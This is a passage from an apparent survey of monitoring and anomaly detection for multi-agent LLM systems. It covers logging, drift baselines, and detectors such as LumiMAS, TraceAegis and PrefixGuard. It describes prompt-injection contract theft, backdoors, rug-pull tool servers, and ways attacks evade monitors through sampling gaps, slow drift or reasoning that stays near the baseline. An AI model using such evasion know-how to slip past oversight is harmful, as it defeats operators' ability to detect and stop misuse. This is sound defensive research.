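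Perfect clocks would not remove the problem, because an agent's action takes time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) divides each action into reading, generating and writing. Generating can take seconds to minutes, and other agents may change the shared information during that time. In Khan's example, a booking agent reads that a trip is on 14 June and starts drafting a reservation. The user then moves the trip to 21 June, but the agent still books 14 June, even though no component has failed.

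Khan calls this stale generation. An agent reads a value at time *r* and commits its own work at time *w*, while another agent writes a different value at a time *u* in between, so that *r* < *u* < *w*. A log with a single time stamp per action cannot reveal this, because the test needs both *r* and *w*. Khan defines four more faults:

- **Phantom tool:** an agent chooses a tool that disappears from the list of available tools before the agent finishes.
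- **Causal cascade:** an action stands even though it relied on another action that the system later cancelled. (This is narrower than the usual meaning of cascade.)
- **Tool-effect reordering:** the system carries out an agent's actions in a different order from the one intended, for example by confirming a payment before making it.
- **Split view:** two copies of the shared memory give different values for the same item at the same time.

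Detecting a causal cascade directly requires a log that records cancellations and the earlier actions each action relied on. For logs without these fields, Khan's method flags any value that an agent read but that no surviving write had produced. According to Khan, this misses no causal cascade but also flags harmless values that were in memory from the start. Logging those starting values as writes removes the false alarms.

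Khan used proof-checking software to verify that the detectors for every fault except split view match their formal specifications. The proofs do not establish that a flagged event did any damage. In Khan's measurements, the share of flagged stale values that changed an agent's decision ranged from 0% for an agent that worked independently to 100% for one with an assessing role.

Nobody knows how often these faults occur in production. Khan invented the trip example and leaves the search for production traces as an open research question. In tests with real models, stale generation occurred at rates of 1%, 35% and 100% in three workloads. But Khan engineered the workloads that produced the 1% and 100% rates, and describes the rates as "a sensitivity check rather than a prevalence finding".

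There is better evidence that such bugs exist in real software. Khan reproduced one in deer-flow, a ByteDance agent application, where one update silently overwrote another. Khan also caused tool effects to occur out of order in LangGraph, one of the frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested.

### Changes to the system itself

If each run's trace includes the prompt version, a monitor can connect a change in an agent's behavior to an edit of its prompt. Suppose someone edits the analyst agent's prompt so that the agent checks the contract before every recommendation, and it goes from rarely opening the contracts folder to opening it every week. Without a record of the edit, the monitor may treat the increase as the start of a theft.

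The trace should also record the versions of the model, the tools and the retrieval index, the searchable store of documents from which an agent fetches passages. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that companies can update such a store independently of the model. The store's parts also depend on each other in ways that no software checks. For instance, the index depends on the model that converted its documents into numbers for searching, so replacing that model can change which passages an agent finds.

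Outside providers can change a model too. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Users had no public list of changes and no way to return to the earlier version. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that produced the response, but these reveal a change only if the provider also changes the model's name.

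Quadri's tool computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the fields that define an agent, such as its prompt, model choice and tools. Editing any of these fields changes the fingerprint, so the company can detect unapproved changes. The log should name the person who approved each version, because an attacker's edit to the prompt would also produce a new version number.

### Storage, delay and privacy

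Full logs grow quickly. OpenTelemetry's field for a model's input contains the chat history, so the log can store earlier messages again with every call. If an agent makes 20 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the log stores 210,000 tokens of input, compared with 20,000 if it stored each message once.

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) considers a bank whose agents sign up new clients, and concludes that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical. It recommends logging less detail overall and monitoring risky deployments more heavily. It also points to network security, where a monitor may record only one packet in 1,000.

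That kind of sampling works poorly for detecting orchestration attacks. If a log keeps a random tenth of events, the chance that it keeps all three of the page visit, the opened contract and the outgoing email is one in 1,000. Keeping a random tenth of whole runs preserves the combinations but leaves nine in ten attacks unrecorded. For a chain with access to contracts, it makes more sense to keep every tool name, recipient and link between steps, and to save space by storing less of the text.

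Checking the records during the run also takes computing power. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic reduced the overhead of its policy-violation classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive one only on the small share that looked risky.

A monitor cannot block an action if the record arrives too late, however fast its check is. Tracing software usually exports a span, the record of one operation, when the operation ends, so a monitor that relies on exported spans receives the record of an email after the email tool has finished. To block the email, the monitor needs the tool name and arguments from the harness before the harness makes the call.

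A complete log of the film task would contain the contract, giving a thief a second place to steal it from. The company could log only the file's name, a confidentiality label and the recipient's domain. Those fields are enough to detect the theft, but an investigator would not find the white text that caused it. Quadri's design keeps raw prompts and answers inside the customer's process and sends out only aggregated data. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared trace format with privacy rules built in from the start, including who can read the data and how long it may be kept.

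Other companies may hold part of the trace. If the film company rented its email agent from a vendor, the film company's log would contain the request and the reply, and the vendor would have the record of what happened in between. A common identifier would help only if the vendor shared that record. Srikumar and Nguyen identify the same obstacle for their bank, because several parties hold its data and do not share it.

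### Logs and the model's internal activity

All these records come from outside the model. Wang notes that telemetry cannot expose a model's hidden reasoning or any step that the software does not report. Someone who runs the model can also record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A detector may find signs of a planted instruction in the activations, and may be less accurate if it has only the messages.

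Companies that use a model through a provider's interface usually receive only its output and some usage data, not its activations. Activations also take up far more space than text. A model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer produces 480,000 numbers for each token, or about a megabyte at two bytes per number, while the token's text takes up only a few bytes. A monitor would normally have to analyse activations as the model runs and discard most of them. It would also still need the tool log, because it can't tell from activations whether the email tool delivered the contract.

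## Building a baseline of normal behaviour

A baseline for the film task could be as simple as a table of how often each agent uses each tool. To build one, an engineer chooses whose behaviour it describes, gathers clean runs, picks features and fits a model to them. The engineer then sets the limit beyond which a new run counts as abnormal and decides when to refit the model.

### Choosing the unit, the runs and the features

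A baseline can cover a single agent, a role that several agents share, or the whole system, and this choice affects what counts as unusual. Staff also use the film task's email agent to write to suppliers, so a baseline of everything the agent does would include many outside emails, and the one carrying the stolen contract would not stand out. A baseline of the agent's work on the film task alone contains no outside emails. A role is a good unit when an orchestrator starts, for example, five identical research agents, because the engineer can pool their runs. A whole-system baseline can include combinations, such as an opened contract and an outside email in the same run, but these are rarer than single calls, so it takes more runs to learn how often they normally occur.

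An event that never occurs in the clean runs may still be normal. An event that happens in 1.5% of runs has a 5% chance of not appearing in any of 200 runs, so an email agent that sent no outside emails in 200 clean runs could still normally send one about every 67 runs.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a framework for banks that use agents, sets four conditions for accepting a baseline. The prompts must cover the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases and hostile inputs. The runs must not vary too much from one another. There must be at least 500 runs for agents that could do the most harm, 200 for a middle tier and 50 for the lowest. People must also read at least 10% of the agent's written reasoning and mark it acceptable.

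The features should include whatever the expected harm would change, such as the price in the wrong-price example and the recipient's domain in the contract theft. *Agent Drift* (2026), a study of how agents degrade over long use, combines twelve measures in an Agent Stability Index. Its three measures of tool use compare how often an agent calls each tool, the order of the calls and the values passed to each tool. (The next section covers models of call order.) A combined index is easy to plot, but it can hide a change in one part. Tool use has a weight of 25% in this index, so an agent could start using its tools very differently and barely change the total if its answers stayed the same.

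### A worked example of tool-use drift

Suppose an agent has four tools. The table gives each tool's share of the agent's calls in the baseline and in a recent window.

| Tool | Baseline share | Recent share | Contribution to divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.0893 |
| Read | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.0811 |
| Write | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.0575 |
| Email | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.2773 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1644 |

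The last column uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares departs from another. If *pᵢ* is the recent share of tool *i* and *qᵢ* is its baseline share, the divergence is the sum of *pᵢ* × ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*) over all tools. It is zero when the shares are identical and positive otherwise. Here it is about 0.164 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Most of it comes from email, whose share has quadrupled.

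A divergence of 0.164 can be normal or unusual, depending on the number of calls in the window. A small sample will rarely match the baseline exactly, even if the agent has not changed. With *k* tools and *n* calls, chance produces an average divergence of about (*k* − 1)/(2*n*). For four tools, that is 0.15 for 10 calls and 0.015 for 100. A value of 0.164 is therefore ordinary after 10 calls, when sending two emails could be enough to produce it, but after 100 calls it is about eleven times the average expected by chance.

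Using the same approximation, the engineer would limit false alarms to 5% of normal windows by setting the threshold at about 0.39 for 10-call windows and 0.039 for 100-call windows. An unchanged agent would reach 0.164 in roughly a third of 10-call windows, but in fewer than one in a million 100-call windows.

However, the formula assumes that calls are independent. An agent that usually searches several times in a row provides less information per call, so chance produces larger divergences than the formula predicts. The engineer can avoid this assumption by building many artificial windows from whole runs drawn at random from the baseline and recording their divergences. A single call to a tool that never appears in the baseline makes the divergence infinite. The usual remedy is to add a small count, such as half a call, to every tool's total before computing the shares.

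*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) uses this divergence in a monitoring tool called RiskGate. The tool tracks tool calls and transaction outcomes separately and sets a limit for each by simulation. It also tightens both limits, because two checks give two chances of a false alarm. Marín and Chaudhary describe an implementation but leave measuring its performance to later work.

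### How a mismatched test flagged healthy agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj apply the same idea to an agent's written reasoning. A separate model turns the reasoning from each run into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning. The baseline is the average embedding of the clean runs. The monitor measures the distance between the baseline and the average embedding of the latest 100 runs as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. They acknowledge that the reasoning a model writes down does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so a stable distance does not prove that the agent is working as before.

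To find out how large this distance gets by chance, an engineer might repeatedly split the clean runs into random halves and measure the distance between them. For the highest tier, this compares 250 runs with 250, whereas the live monitor compares 500 with 100. The chance variation is proportional to the sum of 1 over each sample size, which is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the halves and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the live monitor. The limit from the halves was therefore too tight, and healthy agents in the highest tier exceeded it about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

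A difference of 50% matters so much because the embeddings have 128 dimensions, and chance errors in that many dimensions largely average out. A healthy agent's distance is therefore nearly always close to its expected value. By a rough calculation, the limit was only about 20% above the value expected for two halves, while the live value was typically 50% above that expected value.

The mismatch can also make a limit too loose. In the lowest tier, with only 50 clean runs, the halves have 25 runs each and vary more than the live comparison does. The limit was 0.126 instead of about 0.052, and one drifted agent received only a mild warning.

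The remedy is to calibrate with the sample sizes that the monitor will use:

1. Draw 500 runs at random from the clean runs, allowing repeats, and average their embeddings.
2. Draw another 100 in the same way and average those.
3. Record the distance between the two averages.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and set the limit at the value that only 5% of the distances exceed.

With limits set this way, all ten healthy agents in the simulation stayed at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 times the limit. The seven drifting agents ranged from 3.3 to 8.3 times the limit.

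These agents and their drift were simulated without a language model. The "embeddings" were random vectors scattered around a chosen direction, and the researchers created drift by pushing some of them far to one side. Drift that large is easy to detect. The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence that the new limits are exact, because at the false-alarm rates Narayanan and Nagaraj aimed for (5%, 1% and 10% in the three tiers), ten healthy agents would all pass about 55% of the time. The simulation does show how badly a mismatched calibration can go wrong. That problem would affect real agents too, because it follows from the arithmetic.

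### LumiMAS: learning what whole runs look like

In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) built a baseline of whole runs and tested it on agents that used real language models. They generated more than 2,000 normal runs for each of seven small applications, such as a trip planner and a team that analyses home inspections. Each application had three to five agents.

The system computes 35 features for each agent's part in a run, including how long the agent took, how many tokens it read and wrote, how many tool calls failed, how long its output was and how often it repeated an action. It also converts each language-model output into an embedding of 384 numbers.

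The model of normal runs is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and is trained to rebuild the input from that list. It processes a run's records in order. Because its training data contains only normal runs, it should rebuild those well and unusual ones badly, so the anomaly score is the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Solomon and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the 35 features, another on the embeddings, and a third on the compressed lists from the first two.

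Setting the limit required examples of failure. The researchers used 200 further runs, half of which contained a failure, and chose the limit that best balanced precision and detection rate. A company may have many normal runs but no collection of known failures.

The table gives results for applications built with the CrewAI framework and running on GPT-4o mini. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate. For comparison, the last column gives results for GPT-4o when it read each agent's input and output and judged whether something was wrong.

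| Failure | 35 features | Text | Both | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (unfounded statements) | 64% / 13% | 63% / 20% | 65% / 12% | 21% / 6% |
| Bias (stereotyped assumptions) | 63% / 46% | 67% / 44% | 65% / 33% | 93% / 11% |
| Malicious instruction in the user's request | 83% / 40% | 86% / 23% | 84% / 24% | 90% / 49% |
| Malicious instruction on a web page | 97% / 9% | 91% / 9% | 94% / 6% | 97% / 87% |
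| False information in a document store | 80% / 75% | 71% / 28% | 61% / 65% | 89% / 30% |

The web-page attack lured an agent into following one deceptive link after another, which makes a run long and repetitive, whereas the contract theft adds one file and one email. The backdoor attack, one of three types in the table's third row, may be a closer comparison to the theft. It used a hidden condition to change an agent's behaviour. The combined detector caught 64% of backdoor attacks and 100% of attacks that exhausted the system's resources, with a false-alarm rate of 24% in both cases.

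Combining the features with the text did not always help. When the document store contained false information, the combined detector flagged a larger share of good runs than of bad ones. A single autoencoder fed both kinds of data from the start did better in this case, flagging 82% of bad runs and 38% of good ones, but did worse on hallucination and bias.

The detector needs little compute. The combined version scored a log in 0.057 seconds on average, about 1/148 of the time the fastest language-model judge needed, and used no tokens. Training took under five minutes on a graphics card, or a little over an hour on an ordinary processor. Collecting the runs may take more work. A weekly task such as the film check would take 38 years to produce 2,000 runs, so the company would have to simulate most of them. Solomon and colleagues did not measure how early in a run the detector would raise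 an alarm.

### A second opinion on each alarm

To reduce false alarms, Solomon and colleagues added a language-model classifier that runs only on logs the detector has flagged. It labels each log as one of the five failure types or as benign, and a benign label cancels the alarm. This cut the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average.

It also cancelled some correct alarms. The combined detector's detection rate fell by 1 to 17 percentage points, depending on the failure. When users' requests contained misinformation, for example, false alarms fell from 27% to 7% and detection from 90% to 75%. The classifier took roughly 7 to 13 seconds, so an email could go out before it finished unless the harness held the email back.

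The classifier correctly identified 95% of benign runs but often labelled deliberate attacks as hallucination. Solomon and colleagues suggest that a manipulated agent drifts from its task in much the same way as one that has made a mistake. The alarm is still useful, but the label could mislead whoever responds to it. If the classifier labelled the contract theft a hallucination, the company might rerun the task and let the research agent open the same hostile page again.

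### When the baseline is wrong

Baseline runs that are assumed to be clean may contain attacks. Suppose 5 of 500 runs contain an undetected theft. If people review a random 10% of the runs, as Narayanan and Nagaraj require, there is a 59% chance that they read none of the five. The baseline would then include such thefts as rare but normal behaviour. Searching all the runs for known danger signs, such as outside recipients, would usefully supplement the random sample.

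Collecting the baseline after deployment carries a similar risk. According to Marín and Chaudhary, *Agent Drift* simulated 847 workflows and found that task success fell by 42%, with drift beginning after a median of 73 interactions (interquartile range 52 to 114). If real agents drifted as quickly, a monitor trained on the first 100 interactions would usually include some drifted behaviour in its baseline. These workflows were simulated too, so the figures are a reason to check early behaviour, but they don't establish when real systems will drift.

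Legitimate changes to a system can make a good baseline useless. When Solomon and colleagues gave the trip planner's agents a new tool for checking the weather and left the detector unchanged, the false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording one agent's description without changing its meaning raised the rate only to 27%. Operators should therefore check whether the baseline still fits whenever the trace shows a version change.

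Narayanan and Nagaraj are stricter about changes to the underlying language model. They suspend the agent, discard its baseline and recent runs, collect a new set of clean runs and recalculate the limit before the agent resumes. The new runs should come from a test environment, because a monitor that learned from live runs would also learn any malicious behaviour the update had introduced.

Rare but legitimate tasks cause false alarms until the baseline includes them. A task that accounts for one run in 200 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 200 runs. Sending the lawyer's contract to outside counsel could be such a task. Adding the lawyer's runs to the film baseline would stop the alarm, but it would also make a theft look more normal. A separate baseline for legal requests avoids this if the monitor identifies the type of task from the person's original request. If the monitor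 relied on an agent's description instead, a planted instruction could lead the agent to describe the theft as legal work.

Slow drift is harder to detect if the monitor keeps updating its baseline. Suppose the tool shares in the worked example changed evenly over 30 weeks, with email rising by half a percentage point each week. A monitor that compares each week with the previous four would find email only about 1.25 points above its baseline. The divergence would stay below 0.002, far less than chance produces in 100 calls. By the end, email would have risen from 5% to 20% of calls without triggering an alarm. Measured against a fixed copy of the original baseline, the divergence would reach 0.164. An engineer can keep both baselines, using the recent one to detect sudden changes and the fixed one to measure total drift.

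*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed baseline to monitor tool servers, the outside programs that provide agents with tools. It tests each server with mock calls before use and restricts what the server can do while it runs. It also records the first set of calls as the baseline and compares recent calls with it at regular intervals. A language model judges whether the difference is suspicious, and MCPShield rejects the server if the risk is too high.

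In tests with 76 malicious servers and six language models, the drift check caught only "rug pulls", attacks in which a server behaves well at first and turns malicious later. The two earlier stages made all the detections in the other five groups of attacks. Depending on the model, the drift check caught between 1% and 27% of all rug pulls, and between about 14% and 88% of those that had passed the earlier stages. MCPShield as a whole also wrongly flagged between 2% and 29% of harmless servers, depending on the model.

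If a server is malicious from its first call, a fixed baseline will include the malicious behaviour. An adaptive attacker can also stay within the limit. Narayanan and Nagaraj leave open the case of an attacker who knows the baseline and crafts inputs that change what an agent does while keeping its reasoning close to the baseline.

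## Checking the order of tool calls

A baseline of how often an agent uses each tool cannot distinguish a run that opens a contract and then sends an email from one that does the same things in the opposite order. For ordinary software, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996) that short sequences of system calls could serve as a signature of a normal program. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file. They slid a window a few calls long over records of normal runs and stored which calls followed which. They then counted how many patterns in a new run did not match the stored patterns. For programs such as sendmail, which delivers email, several known intrusions produced more mismatches than normal use did, although the method ignored the calls' arguments.

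Agents are harder to profile in this way. Sendmail follows fixed code and makes so many system calls that the same short sequences keep recurring. An agent's language model generates each call as it goes, so the same request can legitimately lead to calls in several different orders. A whole run may also contain only five or ten calls. Thirty tools can form 900 ordered pairs and 27,000 ordered triples, most of which will never appear in a few hundred clean runs. A monitor for agents also has to check the calls' arguments, such as an email's recipient.

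### Scoring each transition

The simplest sequence model records how often one tool follows another. A transition with baseline probability *p* has a surprise of −ln(*p*), which is close to zero if the transition nearly always happens and large if it is rare. The table compares two invented runs that both start with a search.

| Ordinary run | Probability | Surprise (nats) | Unusual run | Probability | Surprise (nats) |
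|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search → read | 0.70 | 0.36 | Search → read | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Read → summarise | 0.60 | 0.51 | Read → export | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Summarise → reply | 0.80 | 0.22 | Export → email | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Average | | 0.36 | Average | | 2.42 |

With the alarm threshold at 2 nats, the monitor would raise an alarm when the agent requested the export, which brings the average to 2.13. But 1.4% of normal runs that start with a search also go on to read and then export (0.7 × 0.02), and all of these would raise false alarms. If the monitor waited for the email request, only 0.07% of normal runs would still match, but the export would already have happened.

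Averaging over the whole run can hide unusual transitions when the run is long. If the export and the email came after 20 ordinary transitions, the average would be only 0.64, too low to trigger an alarm. Scoring only the last three transitions gives 2.42 regardless of the run's length.

Some attacks don't change the order of tool calls. If a planted instruction makes the agent put confidential text in its reply, the agent still searches, reads, summarises and replies, so the run's average surprise is still 0.36.

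An attack can also be split between agents. Suppose a research agent searches, reads a page and sends a message to a reporting agent, which exports some data and emails it. The research agent often sends a message after reading (probability 0.5), and the reporting agent usually exports data after receiving a message (0.6) and then emails it (0.9). The average surprise is 0.52 in the research agent's log and 0.31 in the reporting agent's. Even if the logs are joined, a model that looks back only one step will treat the export as normal because it follows a message. The model has to look back as far as the web page, either by using longer sequences or by following the recorded links between steps.

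### Comparing a plan with its task

The same order of tool calls can be sensible for one task and wrong for another. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tried two simpler ideas before arriving at a detector that takes the task into account. Advani measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is high only when both are high.

1. The first hypothesis was that a bad run is a statistical outlier. Advani converted every step into an embedding, averaged the embeddings and ran standard outlier detectors on the result. F1 was 0.69 for the best of them and 0.53 for the worst. Averaging dilutes one bad step among several good ones and discards the order.
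2. The second was that a bad run does not match its task. Advani trained an embedding model to place each task close to its own steps and far from those of other tasks. F1 rose to about 0.82, but the model still ignored order and carried over poorly between different trace formats.
3. The third was that a detector has to check both the match with the task and the sequence itself. This became Trajectory Guard, with an F1 of 0.92.

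Trajectory Guard converts the task description into a list of 128 numbers. A recurrent network then reads the steps one at a time, updating a summary that ends as another 128 numbers. Training makes the two lists similar when the steps belong to the task and different when they do not. Like LumiMAS's autoencoders, the network is also trained to rebuild the original steps from its summary. Advani found that using either objective alone worked less well, with an F1 of 0.82 for matching the lists and 0.75 for rebuilding the steps.

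Advani trained the model on 5,752 good sequences and no bad ones, but used artificial anomalies to choose the alarm threshold. GPT-5 made these by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into good sequences, such as closing the music app halfway through a music request. The main test mixed 836 more of these anomalies with good sequences. Trajectory Guard detected 91% of the anomalies with a precision of 94%, which implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 5 or 6%. Gemini Flash 1.5, a general language model used as a judge, did slightly better, with an F1 of 0.95.

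Trajectory Guard's advantage is speed. It took 32 milliseconds per sequence on a graphics card and 161 on an ordinary processor, while the judges that Advani reached over the internet took 557 to 735. A monitor could therefore run it before every tool call. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more, because it summarizes every sequence in 128 numbers, whatever the length.

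Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections of bad runs. It flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of the failed runs in Who&When. Neither collection included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The runs may also have looked unusual simply because they came from systems absent from the training data.

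### Learning which calls depend on others

Two tools may appear in either order if neither depends on the other. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) illustrates this with a clinic agent that looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description, and then gets a checklist from each relevant department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent may consult orthopaedics before psychiatry or the reverse. A baseline of complete sequences would need examples of both orders, and of every other combination of departments.

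TraceAegis instead infers a hierarchy of tools from normal traces. The keyword tool is at the top, the analysis tool is below it, and all the departments share the next level because their order can vary. The system then splits each run into short units that move down the hierarchy. The example becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry. The monitor can therefore recognise a new combination of departments if it already has the unit for each one.

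A language model then summarises the units into rules with conditions. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one trace and arm pain did in another, either symptom justifies the referral under the rule. TraceAegis first checks whether each unit in a new run has appeared before. If they all have, it checks whether the conditions hold. Referring a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the order check but fail the condition check.

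Liu, Ruan and colleagues built a benchmark around the clinic agent and an agent that submits purchasing requests. For each agent, it contains 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces have tool calls in an unfamiliar order, and half have a familiar order but altered content. Running on DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis detected 96% of abnormal clinic traces and 93% of abnormal purchasing traces, compared with 78% and 76% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. TraceAegis's false-alarm rates, inferred from its precision, were about 3% and 7%.

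The largest improvement was on clinic traces with a familiar order, where detections rose from 113 to 148 out of 150. Performance depended on the language model. With Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model, F1 on the purchasing traces was only 0.74. Removing the hierarchy lowered F1 more than removing the rules did. For DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic traces, F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.76 without the hierarchy and to 0.91 without the rules.

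The researchers also tried TraceAegis on a working system at a technology company, where an internal team planted attacks in an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences. In one altered sequence, a payload hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the checks the report was supposed to describe. The test shows that the method can work on a real product's traces, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for it.

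TraceAegis needs traces known to be normal, but no examples of attacks. If those traces included an attacked run, it would count as normal until someone rebuilt the model, because later traces can add relations between tools but never remove them. Liu, Ruan and colleagues present TraceAegis as a way to analyze runs after they end. The order check could run on each unit as it finishes, but they did not measure how early it would raise an alarm.

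### How much the order contributes

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) is the most direct test of which information in a tool-call log matters for detecting attacks. It represents each run as a graph in which every tool call is a node. Some links connect consecutive calls. Others connect a call to a later one whose arguments contain text from the start of the earlier call's result, a sign that the later call reused the result.

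Zavrak then compared two descriptions of each call. The metadata consisted of the tool's name, a short numerical code for its arguments and the length of its response. The content description used embeddings of the arguments and the response. Most of the tests used RAS-Eval, this time with 605 normal runs as well as 3,797 attacked ones. Zavrak trained the classifiers on runs labelled as normal or attacked.

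A graph network using metadata reached an AUROC of only 0.64, while the same type of network using content reached 0.92. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly changed the arguments or falsified the results without changing which tools were called. In this they resemble the malicious reply that still had an average surprise of 0.36.

Splitting the runs at random can hide this weakness, because the same tasks then appear in the training and test sets, and a classifier can memorise which tools go with which task. Using metadata, a graph attention network appeared to reach 0.90 under a random split, but it dropped to 0.64 when all the test tasks were new. Using content, it dropped from 0.99 to 0.89. A company that bought a detector for its 0.90 score could find it little better than guessing on its own tasks.

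The next table shows how the classifiers did with content features on new tasks.

| Classifier | Uses links between calls | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | No | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Random forest (independent decision trees) | No | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| GraphSAGE (graph network) | Yes | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
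| Logistic regression | No | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Graph convolutional network | Yes | 0.902 | 78.9% | 13.1% |
| Plain neural network | No | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Graph attention network | Yes | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | No | 0.891 | 77.7% | 18.0% |

The two best classifiers had no information about order, because they used only the average and maximum of each embedding dimension over all the calls in a run. This appears to contradict Advani, who found that averaging embeddings did not work. Labels probably explain the difference, since Advani's outlier detectors had only normal runs to learn from, while Zavrak's classifiers had thousands of labelled attacks and could learn which features of the text indicated one.

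Links between calls may still be useful despite this result, because Zavrak's way of finding them was crude. It skipped responses longer than 1,000 characters, so it would not link a long web page containing an attacker's address to the email that used the address. The attacks also changed content more than order, so checking the order had little chance to help.

Content features had their own weakness, which was detecting attacks that changed only the arguments. In one test, GraphSAGE detected 37% of these attacks (21 of 57), compared with 82% of those that changed only the results and 87% of those that changed both. Replacing one file path or account identifier with another barely changes an embedding. For such values, a list of approved recipients or files may work better than a classifier.

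Scores also depended heavily on the dataset. On ATBench, which has 999 usable runs, 2,084 tools and typically only two or three calls per run, the best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78. On a mixture of datasets it reached 0.99, but some of the normal runs there came from a source that contributed no attacks, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the source. RAS-Eval has a similar problem, because all the attacked runs used one language model and the normal runs used eight. Zavrak found that the metadata did not reveal which model was used, but could not rule out that the text did.

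The detector reached an AUROC of 0.80 with a tenth of the RAS-Eval training runs labelled, compared with 0.94 with all of them labelled. Pre-training on normal runs did not reliably reduce the number of labels needed. The detector classifies a run only after all its calls are complete.

Labelled examples also help detect accidental failures. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) covers runs that depart from intended behaviour without an error message, wasting time and tokens. The researchers built labelled datasets of 4,275 and 894 examples from two multi-agent systems. According to Zavrak, their detector applied XGBoost to 16 features of each trace and detected up to 98% of failures. Comparing that figure with the others also requires a false-alarm rate.

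Omitted steps are particularly hard to detect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that detectors of loops and odd sequences look for failures that change the shape of a run, which an omission barely does. If the analyst agent in the film task skipped comparing the new price with last year's, its trace would contain ordinary text and tool calls. The paper's detector compares each step with a reference built from successful runs. Asking a language model to judge is not an easy substitute, because in a study the paper cites of runs that falsely appeared successful, no combination of five judges and five prompting methods exceeded an AUROC of 0.65.

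### Predicting failure from the prefix

A detector trained on complete runs may work poorly on unfinished ones, so *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on prefixes, the opening steps of runs. The only labels it needs are whether each past run succeeded or failed. With a horizon of three steps, for example, the training procedure marks a prefix as risky if the run failed within the next three steps.

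PrefixGuard processes each new step as follows:

1. A fixed program extracts the tool, arguments, result, status and similar fields.
2. It converts their text into weighted word counts.
3. A small neural network assigns the step to learned event types, of which there are 16 or 32.
4. A recurrent network combines these with a summary of the earlier steps and updates the risk of failure.

The monitor makes no language-model calls during a run. In one example, an agent tried to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. It repeated several repairs but left the phone on an old network setting. PrefixGuard raised an alarm at step 13, seven steps before the run ended in failure.

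Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on four benchmarks covering web browsing, customer service and other computer tasks. They set the alarm threshold to flag about 10% of successful runs, although the actual rate on new runs can differ. Averaged over the horizons, the monitor detected 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark.

PrefixGuard also gave earlier warnings than older methods. DeepLog and LogBERT, two detectors that learn normal sequences in computer logs, caught only 8% to 56% of failures. A network that predicts outcomes from tool names and statuses and a detector based on activity counts each caught at least 81% on three of the benchmarks, but their alarms usually came just before the end. On a scale of how early the first alarm arrives, PrefixGuard averaged 0.15 to 0.39 and the older methods averaged 0.03 to 0.12.

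The order of steps again mattered less than their content. Huang and colleagues compared recurrent networks with a network that used the same step records but kept no sequential state. Their reported differences imply that reading the steps in order changed the area under the precision–recall curve by −0.5 to +2.8 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Replacing tool names with full step records increased it by 13 to 22 points.

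Rules about order can still add useful information. The researchers converted PrefixGuard's learned events into a small state diagram and combined it with a rule requiring a read between any two writes. Among prefixes that had reached the same state, the chance of failure within three steps was 10% when the agent had done the required read and 31% when it had broken the rule.

One drawback of learning from outcomes is that a run can be attacked and still count as a success. The run in which the film company's contract was stolen probably would, because it still produced its recommendation. Huang and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they checked 359 customer-service runs in a simulated shop against five rules, such as refunding only to an approved payment method. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. Huang and colleagues also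 did not test PrefixGuard on tasks or agents absent from its training data.

### Finding the faulty step during a run

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the step that needs correcting. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to read a multi-agent run after every turn and either let it continue or name the faulty step and agent. The model looks for the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the failed run succeed.

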